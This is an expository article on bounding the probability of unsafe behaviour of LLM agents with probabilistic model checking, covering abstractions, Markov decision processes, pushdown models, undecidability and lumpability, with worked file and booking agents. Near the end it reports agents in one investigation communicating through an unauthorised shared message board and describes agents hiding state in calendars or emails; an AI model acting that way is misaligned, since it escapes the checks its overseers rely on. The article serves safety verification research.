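# Finite Models of AI Agents: Abstraction, Bounded Horizons and the Probability of Unsafe Behaviour

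## Agents, Markov models and the probability of reaching an unsafe state

An AI agent is a language model that acts on the world through software tools. It reads files, runs commands or sends messages, then uses the results to pick its next action. Anyone who deploys one would like to know how likely it is to cause harm, such as by deleting files that their owner wanted to keep. Probabilistic model checking is a standard technique for answering such questions. The analyst lists the states a system can be in and the probability of each move between them, and a program called a model checker calculates the probability that the system ever enters a bad state. The basic algorithms date from the 1980s, and engineers have since applied them to systems such as airbag controllers and pacemakers, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker recount in *Probabilistic Model Checking*.

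The technique needs a finite list of states, but the number of states an agent can reach may have no limit. Its transcript grows with every step, it can keep writing files, and often nothing fixes in advance how many steps it will take. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), the prevailing design joins a context window of limited size (the text the language model can read at once) to very large external databases. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states, although a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 already allow 10^5000 different sequences. The storage around the model, however, has no limit. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) shows that an agent with a memory module and simple tools can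 imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever do harm.

Analysts therefore do the calculation on a finite model of the agent. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but it is much harder to tell whether the resulting probability holds for the agent itself.

### One turn of the agent loop

An agent has two parts. The *controller* is an ordinary program that runs the loop, selects what to keep between steps and lists the allowed actions. The *policy*, usually the language model, picks one of those actions, possibly at random.

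Take an agent whose user wants a folder cleaned up. At the start of a turn the controller collects an observation, say a directory listing. It searches the agent's stored notes for anything relevant and builds a prompt out of the standing instructions, the notes it found and the recent history. The policy reads the prompt and picks an action: ask the user whether the old drafts can go, or just delete them. A tool carries out the action, the controller may write something to memory, and the next turn begins with whatever the tool returned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the turn into symbols:

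$$c_t = R(o_t, M), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid [s_t; c_t; h_t]), \qquad M \leftarrow W(M, e_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $M$ the memory store, $R$ the search that retrieves the relevant notes $c_t$, $s_t$ the standing instructions and $h_t$ the recent history. $W$ is the rule that writes the new experience $e_t$ to memory. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", since the same prompt can lead the policy $\pi_\theta$ to different actions. Users and tools are unpredictable too, so the question has to be about a probability.

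A command-line tool accepts infinitely many strings, while the formal models assume a finite set of actions. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the analyst sorts a tool's possible arguments into finitely many classes, for instance by treating all invalid inputs as a single symbol.

### From configurations to abstract states

A *configuration* is everything about the agent and its environment at one moment: the transcript so far, the notes in memory, the contents of every file, and the point the controller has reached in its program. A run passes through a sequence of configurations, but its *trace* records only the observations and actions, in order. The folder agent's trace might be a directory listing, a question to the user, the reply "not yet", the question again, the reply "yes", and then the deletion. Koohestani and colleagues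 build their theory on traces because all agent frameworks produce them, despite large internal differences, and because model checkers already work with sets of possible executions. The randomness in the policy and the environment gives each possible trace a probability.

An *abstraction map* sends every configuration to one of finitely many abstract states. A common way to define one is with *predicates*, yes-or-no facts such as "the user has confirmed" and "a file the user wanted is gone". Two predicates give at most four abstract states, however long the transcripts are. The *unsafe set* contains the abstract states that count as harm.

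This step discards a lot of information. For example, a configuration in which the agent is about to ask for the first time and one in which the user has ignored nine requests both map to the state "not confirmed, nothing lost".

### Markov chains, decision processes and schedulers

In a *Markov chain*, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A chain consists of a set of states, an initial state and a matrix $P$, where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step and every row sums to 1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the example of a robot on a grid of six squares, one of which is a hazard. From its starting square, the robot stays put with probability 0.2, goes east with probability 0.35, south with 0.4 and south-east with 0.05. The same probabilities apply whenever it returns to that square. The probability of a path is the product of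 the probabilities of its moves.

Treating an agent this way relies on the *Markov assumption* that, given the abstract state and the action, earlier history does not affect what happens next. This is doubtful for the user who has ignored nine requests, because the tenth is probably less likely to get a response than the first was.

A chain also needs a probability for every transition, and these are often unknown. In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, each state offers one or more actions, and each action has probabilities for the next state, but the model assigns no probabilities to the choice of action. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives the example of a system that can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise starts over, or by a risky one, which succeeds with probability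 0.5 and otherwise fails completely. The probability of failure depends on the *scheduler*, the rule for choosing actions. A scheduler that always chooses the safe procedure never fails, and one that always chooses the risky procedure fails with probability 0.5. A third, which chooses the risky procedure with probability 0.4 at the first opportunity and the safe one ever after, fails with probability 0.2. A model checker computes the minimum and maximum probabilities over all schedulers, here 0 and 0.5.

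The literature also calls a scheduler a "policy", "strategy" or "adversary", which is confusing here because a scheduler can stand for more than an agent's policy. If the analyst knows how often the language model picks each action, those frequencies go into the Markov model, which becomes a Markov chain if no other choices are open. If the analyst doesn't know, the choice of action stays open, and the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state then covers any language model, including one trying to do harm. The environment can also leave choices open, such as whether a tool fails when nobody has measured its failure rate, or which of two processes runs first.

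A scheduler's choices can depend on the full history of the run, so a language model that rereads its transcript at every turn still counts as a scheduler. In an ordinary MDP, these choices can also depend on the whole current state, including facts that no observation has revealed to the agent. The maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state is then an overestimate for the real agent, usually slight but sometimes larger.

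### Computing the probability

The *reachability probability* is the probability that a run ever enters the unsafe set $B$. Its bounded version asks about entry within $k$ steps, and the number of steps an analyst decides to check is the *horizon*, $T$. For a Markov chain, write $p_k(s)$ for the probability of entering $B$ within $k$ steps from state $s$. Then $p_k(s) = 1$ whenever $s$ is in $B$, $p_0(s) = 0$ everywhere else, and for $k \geq 1$ outside $B$

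$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, p_{k-1}(s').$$

To do harm within $k$ steps, an agent that is still safe has to make one move and then do harm within the $k-1$ steps that remain. So its risk is the average of its successors' risks, weighted by how likely each successor is. In an MDP the worst case takes the most dangerous action available at each point, where $A(s)$ is the set of actions that state $s$ allows:

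$$p_k(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, p_{k-1}(s').$$

The computer starts at $k = 0$ and makes one pass through the transitions for each further step.

Without a limit on steps, the risks in a Markov chain solve a system of linear equations:

$$x(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in B, \\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to } B, \\ \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, x(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

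Without the middle line, an agent that has finished and stays finished would contribute the equation $x = x$, which any number satisfies. For an MDP, a maximum over actions goes in front of the sum, so the equations are no longer linear. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* describes three ways to solve them: linear programming, repeated improvement of a trial scheduler, and value iteration, which runs the bounded recursion until the values converge.

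### A file agent, worked through

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file agent has not yet had its user's confirmation. On each turn it stays unconfirmed with probability 0.60, gets confirmation with probability 0.38 and does harm with probability 0.02. Once it has confirmation it finishes safely. The confirmed state contributes no risk, so the recursion for the unconfirmed state shrinks to

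$$p_k = 0.02 + 0.60\, p_{k-1}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_k = 0.05\,(1 - 0.6^k).$$

| Steps allowed | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.0497 |
| no limit | 0.05 |

The unbounded equation $x = 0.02 + 0.60x$ has the same solution, 0.05, because the agent leaves the unconfirmed state with probability 0.40 per turn, and one-twentieth of that probability, 0.02, leads to harm.

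Giving the agent a second action turns the chain into an MDP. Besides asking, the agent can now delete on its own judgement, which destroys something valuable with probability 0.04 and otherwise finishes the job. With no limit on steps, the worst scheduler keeps asking, at a risk of 0.05, and the best one deletes straight away, at 0.04. Asking is riskier in this example because every extra turn carries its own 2% risk, even though it looks like the cautious option. With exactly two steps to go, the worst scheduler asks first and deletes on the last turn, for a risk of $0.02 + 0.60 \times 0.04 = 0.044$. This is higher than the risk of asking twice (0.032) or deleting at once (0.04).

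So the worst case under a horizon can depend on how many steps are left. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that without a horizon, a scheduler that depends only on the current state is enough to attain the maximal reachability probability. This is convenient because an MDP has infinitely many schedulers that depend on history but only finitely many that always pick the same action in the same state.

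### What the model checkers do

Nobody does these sums by hand for a model of any size. Two widely used programs for the purpose are PRISM and Storm. In the PRISM language, which Storm also accepts, the original file agent takes a few lines:

```
dtmc
module agent
  // 0 unconfirmed, 1 confirmed, 2 harm, 3 finished
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.60:(s'=0) + 0.38:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> (s'=3);
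  [] s>=2 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
```

The keyword `dtmc` means discrete-time Markov chain. Each line that begins with brackets has a condition on the left of the arrow and the possible next values, with their probabilities, on the right. The query `P=? [ F<=5 s=2 ]` gives the probability of harm within five steps, and `P=? [ F s=2 ]` gives the probability of harm at any time. For an MDP, the analyst writes `Pmax=?` or `Pmin=?` instead. The checker explores every state the model can reach, sets aside those whose answer is clearly 0 or 1, and solves the equations for the rest. On request, it can also return the worst scheduler, which shows which action leads to harm and in which state.

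Volk and colleagues demonstrate all this on a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The full game has about 22,500 states, and the best play wins with probability 0.6314. When they loosened the solver's precision from its default of 10^-6 to 0.1, this figure dropped to 0.5815. When they let the probability of each face of the die vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6, the best achievable probability of winning ranged from 0.4315, when the die's probabilities were chosen against the players, to 0.7961, when they were chosen in the players' favour. This effect is much larger than that of the players' strategy. The numerical error is easy to fix, but sensitivity to the input probabilities is a more serious worry for agents, whose probabilities are almost always estimates.

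By default, PRISM stops iterating when two successive rounds differ by less than 10^-6, but a small change does not guarantee a small error. In the file agent, the remaining error is 1.5 times the last change, which is harmless. If the agent stayed unconfirmed with probability 0.999 per turn, the remaining error would be 999 times the last change. PRISM also offers interval iteration, which converges on the answer from above and below, and an exact mode for relatively small models.

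Size is the tighter constraint. According to the PRISM manual, a typical PC can handle between 10^7 and 10^8 states. Each new predicate can double the number of abstract states, so about 23 to 26 yes-or-no facts about an agent are enough to reach that limit if every combination can occur. The user is also responsible for keeping the model finite. Volk and colleagues warn that state exploration may never end if the variables include an unbounded counter or list, and an agent's transcript is such a list.

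### Making the model finite, and what can go wrong

One way to make an agent's model finite is to merge configurations, as an abstraction map does. Kwiatkowska and Parker report an abstraction of a self-stabilisation protocol that reduced 1,048,575 states to 627. The other way is to cap resources, so that the agent can take at most $T$ steps and can read and store only a limited number of tokens and bytes, respectively. A capped agent has finitely many configurations, but usually far too many to list, so analysts tend to merge them as well. A model with a cap on steps also doesn't show what the agent would do after step $T$.

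A model or bound is *sound* if it never gives a lower risk than the real system has. Merging states can easily make a model unsound. Suppose the file agent's 0.02 probability of harm per turn is an average of 0.01 in private folders, where two thirds of the recorded turns took place, and 0.04 on a shared drive. For a task that stays on the shared drive, if the chance of staying unconfirmed is still 0.60, the true risk is $0.04/0.40 = 0.10$, but the chain gives 0.05.

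The standard fix is to keep every set of probabilities found among the configurations in an abstract state, instead of averaging them, and let a scheduler choose among them. The scheduler can always reproduce the real system's behaviour, so the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state is at least as high in the abstract model as in the original. Kwiatkowska and Parker give this relation for abstractions of MDPs in general. In the example, the sound bound is 0.10. The bound can be too high because the scheduler may also combine behaviours that no real run combines, and a bound of 1 is always sound but gives no information.

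*Coverage* is the share of the agent's possible behaviours, run lengths and environments to which a result applies. The file agent's figure of 0.046 applies to runs of at most five steps, with users who confirm at the stated rate. It may be sound for those runs and still cover very little of what the agent does in a working week. Most guarantees in current practice are similarly narrow. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works, to be the most mature way of enforcing safety. However, its guarantees apply only to single steps or short horizons. They found no approach that combined soundness with scalability and the other properties they looked for.

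Researchers have several kinds of evidence on when a finite model can stand in for an agent. There are proofs about an agent's memory, about merging and about horizons. Some researchers check a policy exhaustively on an environment they know completely, while others learn the model from logs of past runs, as in *ProbGuard* (2025). Statistical tests can check whether a learned model has left out history that matters. There are also worst-case bounds that hold for every controller, which researchers have begun to test in experiments.

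## Proofs about memory: which agents have an exact finite model

Some controllers keep so little information between steps that a finite model can reproduce their traces exactly. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Koohestani and colleagues classify controllers by what they can store between steps and how they can retrieve it. A controller with a fixed amount of memory corresponds to a finite automaton. One with a stack, which can grow without limit but exposes only its top item, corresponds to a pushdown automaton. The most powerful kind corresponds to a Turing machine and has a store, such as a folder of notes, that it can extend indefinitely and read in any order. Analysts can therefore use established theory about these machines to determine what an algorithm can work out about each kind of agent.

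| Memory between steps | Set of possible traces | Model with probabilities | Probability of reaching an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Regular | Finite Markov chain or MDP | Computable |
| One unbounded stack | Context-free | Probabilistic pushdown model | Computable if all probabilities are known, but not for every MDP |
| Unbounded read-write store | Recursively enumerable | Infinite in general | No general algorithm |

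A set of traces is *regular* if a machine with finitely many states can recognise it, and *context-free* if such a machine can recognise it with a stack added. A set is *recursively enumerable* if some program can list its members, even if no program can decide for every trace whether it belongs to the set.

An agent's class depends on its configuration, so a single software framework can appear in several rows. Koohestani and colleagues put the framework LangGraph in the fixed-memory class or the stack class, depending on its settings. Auto-GPT-style agents, which write and reread files without limit, go in the last row. Their worked example is an agent asked to "book a flight to London for under $500", with tools for searching flights, checking a calendar and booking. They design it once for each kind of memory.

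### Booking with a fixed set of slots

The simplest booking agent fills in slots for the destination, the date, the budget and the user's confirmation, then calls the booking tool. Each slot takes its value from a finite list. With 200 destinations, 365 dates, 50 price bands, an "empty" option for each of those three slots, and a yes-or-no confirmation, there are about 7.5 million combinations, which a model checker can handle.

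To prove that such an agent has a regular set of traces, Koohestani and colleagues build the automaton directly. Its states are the abstract states. It has an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ labelled $(a,u)$ whenever some configuration in $s$ can receive observation $a$, take action $u$ and end up in $s'$. Any real run follows these arrows, so the automaton accepts every real trace. It might also accept traces that no run produces, because one configuration can account for the arrow into $s'$ and a different one for the arrow out of it.

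A condition called "exact for control" excludes this. Write $\alpha$ for the abstraction map. For any two configurations $c$ and $d$ with the same abstract state, and for every observation $a$, the condition requires

$$\{(\alpha(c'),u) : c \xrightarrow{a/u} c'\} = \{(\alpha(d'),u) : d \xrightarrow{a/u} d'\},$$

where the arrow stands for one step of the agent. Merged configurations must allow the same actions and lead to the same abstract states. Whichever configuration a run has actually reached, it can then follow any arrow out of its abstract state, so every path through the automaton is the path of a real run. The proof also assumes that the policy gives each allowed action a probability above zero.

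This is enough to settle some safety questions without probabilities. If every path to the booking tool passes through the user's confirmation, the agent can't book without it, whatever the language model outputs.

### The same options with different probabilities

Koohestani and colleagues also state that the finite Markov chain or MDP gives every trace the same probability as the real agent does. They argue that each abstract state has finitely many successors and that the policy and the environment determine a distribution over them. But "exact for control" compares only which moves are possible, not how likely they are, so an abstract state may not have a single distribution over its successors.

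Suppose two configurations have every slot full except the confirmation, and in one of them the user has also written that fares go up tonight. Both allow the agent to ask for confirmation or to book straight away, so merging them satisfies the condition. But the language model might book without asking with probability 0.01 in the ordinary case and 0.20 when it has read about the fares. A single averaged probability would then understate the risk for the user who mentioned the fares, as it did for the file agent on the shared drive. Preserving the probabilities requires the stronger condition that merged configurations also have the same probability of moving to each abstract state.

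A stricter reading of the theorem avoids this example. The definition of a fixed-memory agent requires the control state to encode all lasting information that can influence later decisions. If that includes everything in the prompt, the control state needs a separate slot for the remark about fares, and the policy's probabilities then depend only on the control state and the latest observation. Koohestani and colleagues list the prompt among their limitations because a language model's context is a form of memory that the controller's declared state may not include.

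Even then, the environment can have a memory. If an airline raises its price each time somebody searches for the same flight, the next observation depends on how many searches came before, even when the slots hold the same values. So the theorem about sets of traces holds, but the theorem about probabilities needs assumptions about the language model and the outside world that nobody can confirm by inspecting the controller.

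### How many histories the agent can tell apart

A deterministic agent that takes one action after each observation can be implemented exactly with a finite set of memory states if and only if its observation histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. Two histories are equivalent if the agent would act identically after both, whatever observations came next. This result is a version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory.

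Histories that lead a machine to the same state have the same future, so a machine with $n$ states gives at most $n$ classes. Conversely, the classes can serve as the states of a machine, because a new observation takes all the histories in a class to the same next class. Otherwise, some continuation would distinguish two histories in the same class. The number of classes is therefore the smallest number of states the machine needs.

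A booking agent that asks its user to confirm after every third search needs only three states. If it has to read back every fare it has found, in order, no finite number of states is enough, because any two different lists of fares require different answers. In practice, the agent forgets the earliest fares once the list no longer fits in its memory.

With a random policy, it is natural to call two histories equivalent if they give every possible future the same probability. If there are finitely many classes, they again form an exact finite model. But this requirement is very hard to satisfy, because rewording a sentence in the transcript probably shifts a language model's output probabilities slightly, and any shift puts the original and reworded histories in different classes. For most language models, an exact model would therefore have to distinguish nearly all possible contents of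 the context window.

### The context window as a state space

A context window can hold only finitely many different texts, so an exact finite model exists. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that a language model with $T$ token types and a window of $K$ tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all sequences of up to $K$ tokens. At each step the model appends a token, and once the window is full the oldest token drops out. The contents of the window determine the probabilities of the next token, so the Markov assumption holds exactly. To illustrate, they trained a small model on a sequence of 40 binary digits. With two token types and a window of three, the chain has $2+4+8=14$ states, and they obtained the whole transition matrix by prompting the model with each possible sequence.

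The construction is too large to calculate with at realistic sizes. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000 positions allow $(10^5)^{200{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different full windows, far more than any model checker can handle. For GPT-3, a much smaller model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues count about $10^{9632}$ non-zero transitions, compared with $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text.

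Most of these sequences are gibberish, but the number of meaningful ones is still enormous. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates it at around $T b^{K-1}$, where $b$ is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. Even if $b$ were only 10, there would be $10^5 \times 10^{199{,}999} = 10^{200{,}004}$ meaningful windows.

The exact chain is also unhelpful for questions about runs with no limit on steps. Zekri and colleagues show that it can get from any full window to any other in $K$ steps with a probability of at least some $\varepsilon > 0$. A model left to generate forever will therefore produce every possible text with probability 1. This means that the unbounded reachability probability of any harmful command is 1, no matter how well developers have trained the model. Models differ in how long this takes. In the small example, the chain settled into its long-run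 behaviour after about 300 steps at the ordinary sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) and after about 30 steps when the temperature was doubled. At a temperature of 0.2, it had still not settled after a million steps. Real agents stop at some point, and many systems never sample very unlikely tokens, so the result doesn't mean that every deployed agent will do harm.

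### A stack of subtasks

The second booking agent keeps a stack of task frames. It starts with a frame for planning the trip. When the user asks it to check the calendar before booking, the controller puts a calendar frame on top, completes that subtask, removes the frame and returns to the trip. Subtasks can open further subtasks to any depth, so the agent has infinitely many configurations, but it can read only the top frame.

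Koohestani and colleagues adapt the earlier proof by adding a stack to the automaton. Each arrow depends on the top item of the stack as well as the abstract state, and may replace that item with several others or with none. The automaton can copy every move of the controller, so the set of traces is context-free. Adding probabilities to the arrows turns the automaton into a probabilistic pushdown model.

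In general, no finite Markov chain reproduces such a model, but its description is finite, so we can still calculate with it. Etessami and Yannakakis, in *Recursive Markov Chains, Stochastic Grammars, and Monotone Systems of Nonlinear Equations*, study collections of finite Markov chains that can call one another, as procedures do in a program. They show that these collections are equivalent to probabilistic pushdown systems. The basic quantity in their analysis is the probability that a call ever returns.

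Suppose that a task spawns two subtasks with probability 0.6 and otherwise finishes at once, and that each subtask behaves in the same way. Let $x$ be the probability that a task and everything under it eventually finish. Both subtasks have to finish if there are any, so

$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, $2/3$ and 1. To see which one is right, let $x_k$ be the probability of finishing with at most $k$ levels of tasks. Then $x_0 = 0$ and $x_k = 0.4 + 0.6x_{k-1}^2$.

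| Levels allowed | Probability of finishing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.548 |
| 4 | 0.580 |
| 10 | 0.648 |
| no limit | 0.667 |

If $x_{k-1}$ is at most $2/3$, then $x_k$ is at most $0.4 + 0.6 \times 4/9 = 2/3$, so the sequence never passes the smaller solution. Every run that finishes does so at some finite depth, so the sequence converges to the true probability, which is therefore $2/3$. In the remaining third of runs, the agent keeps opening subtasks faster than it closes them and never finishes. Etessami and Yannakakis prove in general that the termination probabilities are the least non-negative solution of such a system.

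In a finite chain, whether the agent is certain to finish depends only on which transitions exist, but in these models it also depends on their probabilities. For example, a task that spawns two subtasks with probability $c$ is certain to finish when $c \leq 1/2$, but finishes with probability $(1-c)/c$ when $c$ is larger. At $c = 1/2$, the iteration above converges so slowly that 20 bits of precision take more than 100,000 rounds. The finishing probabilities can also be irrational even when all the transition probabilities are rational, which cannot happen in a finite chain. Etessami and Yannakakis give a version of Newton's method that usually converges much faster. They also prove that an algorithm can approximate the probabilities to any precision using a moderate amount of memory, though it may take a very long time.

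Reaching an unsafe state reduces to the same kind of calculation. The trick is to treat harm as an exception that empties the stack and ends the run, so that a task has two ways to end. Let each task now do harm with probability 0.01, finish with probability 0.39 and spawn two subtasks with probability 0.60. Write $y$ for the probability that it returns safely and $h$ for the probability that harm occurs. With the subtasks running one after the other,

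$$y = 0.39 + 0.6y^2, \qquad h = 0.01 + 0.6\,(h + yh).$$

The least solutions are $y \approx 0.623$ and $h \approx 0.377$. A 1% risk of harm per task becomes a 38% risk for the whole job, because a run that never finishes starts infinitely many tasks and almost surely does harm in one of them.

A finite model that stops at ten levels and counts every deeper run as safe gives a risk of 0.08. This is correct if the controller ends the run at ten levels. If the agent has no such limit, the model is unsound, and the true risk is almost five times as high.

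An analyst can get a sound upper bound on the risk by guessing a solution and checking the guess. Putting $y = 0.63$ and $h = 0.46$ into the right-hand sides gives 0.6281 and 0.4599, both slightly smaller than the guesses. The iteration starts at zero and each round preserves the ordering, so its values never exceed the guesses, and the risk is at most 0.46.

Other questions about a stack agent are also computable when every probability is known. Esparza, Kučera and Mayr prove this in *Model Checking Probabilistic Pushdown Automata* for a broad class of properties of infinite runs, such as "a confirmation follows every booking".

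Analysis is much harder if the analyst leaves the agent's choices open. Koohestani and colleagues propose a pushdown MDP for this case and state that it supports questions about the probability of reaching a state. But *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2005) had already shown that no algorithm can compute the highest achievable probability of ending in a chosen way if subtasks can return several results, such as "found" and "not found". For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm can even distinguish cases where this probability is 1 from cases where it is below $\varepsilon$.

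If each subtask can return in only one way, an algorithm exists for the termination probability. But the exception that signals harm is a second way to return, so this result does not directly cover the safety question. The usual method of computing a worst case over every possible language model may therefore be unavailable for agents with a stack.

### Unlimited notes

The third booking agent saves fares, web pages and notes in files and can reread them at any time. It can keep searching and refining its notes without limit. Koohestani and colleagues prove that the traces of such an agent are recursively enumerable. Their proof uses a program that simulates all the agent's runs, going one step further each time, and prints each trace as it appears.

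They also claim the converse, that every recursively enumerable set is the set of traces of some agent. Their construction runs a program in the agent's store and outputs a trace when the program accepts it. This works only if traces must be complete runs. The beginning of a run is also a finite interaction, so an agent that can produce "search, ask, book" would also have the trace "search, ask". But a recursively enumerable set need not contain the beginnings of its members.

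The undecidability result holds without this converse. For any computer program, we can build an agent that runs it step by step in its notes and books a flight without permission if the program ever halts. The probability of an unauthorised booking is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that estimated this probability to within 0.49 for every such agent would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

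An analyst who knows the step probabilities can still add up the probabilities of all harmful runs of up to 100 steps, then 1,000, and so on. These sums are lower bounds that rise towards the true risk. If a bound exceeds the acceptable level, the agent is too dangerous to deploy. But the analyst can never conclude from a low bound that the agent is safe, because the harm may come later.

Designers add the notes anyway because limited memory can make an agent much slower. According to *Computability of Agentic Systems*, an agent that can look up its own earlier results can complete $N$ interdependent tasks in roughly $N^2$ steps, whereas one confined to a stack may need about $2^N$ because it keeps redoing earlier work.

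The same paper explains that, to go beyond the stack class, an agent needs lookups that depend on its position in an unlimited history, such as retrieving the note before the current one. A large database alone is not enough. If each query comes only from the current context window, there are finitely many possible queries, so the agent can refer to only finitely many notes and remains in the stack class.

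The two classifications disagree about ReAct, a common design in which the language model alternates written reasoning with tool calls. *Computability of Agentic Systems* puts ReAct in the stack class because it treats the reasoning as nested subtasks. Koohestani and colleagues classify ReAct as having fixed memory if its history has a limit, and unbounded memory if the agent can accumulate material and reread it at will. Applying either theorem therefore requires checking what a particular ReAct agent stores.

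### Why a universal verifier is impossible and a check on one agent is not

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI. Given any supposedly perfect verifier, an opponent could build an AI system that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well otherwise, so the verifier would be wrong about that system.

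The argument assumes that the verifier must handle every possible program. Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, and that if its input has $L$ bits, a program can check all $2^L$ inputs. The outer loop that turns a language model into an agent may never end, so halting is no longer guaranteed. A counter that forces the agent into a final state restores the guarantee. They suggest that designers keep the number of possible states nearer to $2^{80}$ than to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Even $2^{80}$, about $10^{24}$, is well beyond what today's model checkers can usually handle.

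In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that safety cannot be verified in general even for finite machines. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so no general procedure can certify a safety property across every possible finite hardware configuration. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed finite structure, though the search may take impractically long.

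Someone who deploys a booking agent wants to know about that agent, with its particular controller, tools and limits, and doesn't need a procedure that works on all programs. Undecidability does not rule out a proof about a particular agent, even one with unlimited memory. If the controller gives the agent no way to make payments, through a tool or otherwise, a model with a single abstract state is enough to prove that the agent cannot pay for anything.

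The universal results matter when the agent changes. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after a system next modifies itself, so an agent that rewrites its own code needs a new check for each version. Replacing the language model is less of a problem if the analysis left the policy's choices open, because a worst case over all schedulers already covers the new model.

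### Memory that the controller does not declare

All these classifications assume that the analyst knows where the agent can store information. Koohestani and colleagues state that they limit the controller's memory but not the power of external tools. Suppose the slot-filling booking agent gets a tool for adding calendar entries. It can now write a rejected fare into an entry for next December and read it back a week later. The calendar has no fixed size, so an agent classified as finite now has unbounded storage. The agent could also store information in emails to itself or comments on a shared document. An exact finite model of the whole system requires the environment to be finite too, or a controller that prevents the agent from reading back what it has written.

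Some recent designs have no fixed controller. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes agents in which the language model writes the program that runs the loop. That program determines what goes into the next prompt, which results to keep and whether to start other agents. In O'Connor's formal model, the program surrounding the language model, called the harness, is a function $h$ that takes the current state and the language model's output and returns the next state. An ordinary harness limits which next states the language model can bring about. In a self-programmed agent, the language model can in effect choose any next state, and O'Connor proves that it can set up any computable agent loop this way. These agents therefore have no fixed memory interface to inspect.

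In the experiments, the agents mostly used this freedom for simple purposes such as discarding old tool results, and they rarely delegated work to other agents. When asked to coordinate other agents running at the same time, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22. The person who runs a self-programmed agent still chooses which tools it can use, such as those for reading and writing files, so a finite model of the agent would have to be based on those permissions.

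### Several agents at once

If several agents each have a fixed amount of memory and take turns, the combined system also has finitely many states, because each of its states is a list of the agents' individual states. Koohestani and colleagues treat the order of turns either as random or as an open choice for the scheduler. The difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with 20 states each give 3.2 million combinations, which is manageable, but ten give about $10^{13}$.

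They claim that a similar result holds for agents with private stacks, but this is doubtful. Suppose one agent opens $n$ nested subtasks, a second opens $m$, the first closes all of its subtasks, and then the second closes all of its own. A single stack cannot keep track of both numbers, since it would have to remove the second agent's frames before it could reach the first agent's. The set of combined traces therefore need not be context-free, even if the agents never communicate. If the agents can exchange even short messages, together they can run any program, because one stack can hold everything to the left of a position on a Turing machine's tape and the other everything to the right.

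Agents with a fixed amount of memory also gain this power if they share an unbounded store. The store serves as the tape, and the agents' combined control states serve as the machine's internal state. Each agent can be simple, and checking them separately would not reveal the problem. An analyst who multiplies the agents' state spaces therefore has to show first that they share no such store, and the intended design is not enough to establish this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

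## Proofs about abstraction: when merging states preserves probabilities

The booking agent whose user remarked on rising fares showed that merged configurations need more in common than the same possible moves. Kemeny and Snell stated the missing condition for Markov chains in 1960, under the name *lumpability*. Any two merged configurations must have the same total probability of moving into each abstract state. Let $P(c,c')$ be the probability of moving from configuration $c$ to $c'$, and $\alpha$ the abstraction map. For all $c$ and $d$ with $\alpha(c) = \alpha(d)$, and for every abstract state $t$, the condition requires

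$$\sum_{c':\,\alpha(c')=t} P(c,c') \;=\; \sum_{c':\,\alpha(c')=t} P(d,c').$$

The "exact for control" condition depends only on which of these moves are possible. Lumpability also requires the total probability of moving into each merged state to match. Suppose the file agent's user can confirm by typing "yes" or by clicking a button. In one folder the user types with probability 0.30 and clicks with probability 0.08, and in another the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.28. Both folders give a total of 0.38 for the state "confirmed", so if the other totals also match, merging the two folders leaves the risk unchanged.

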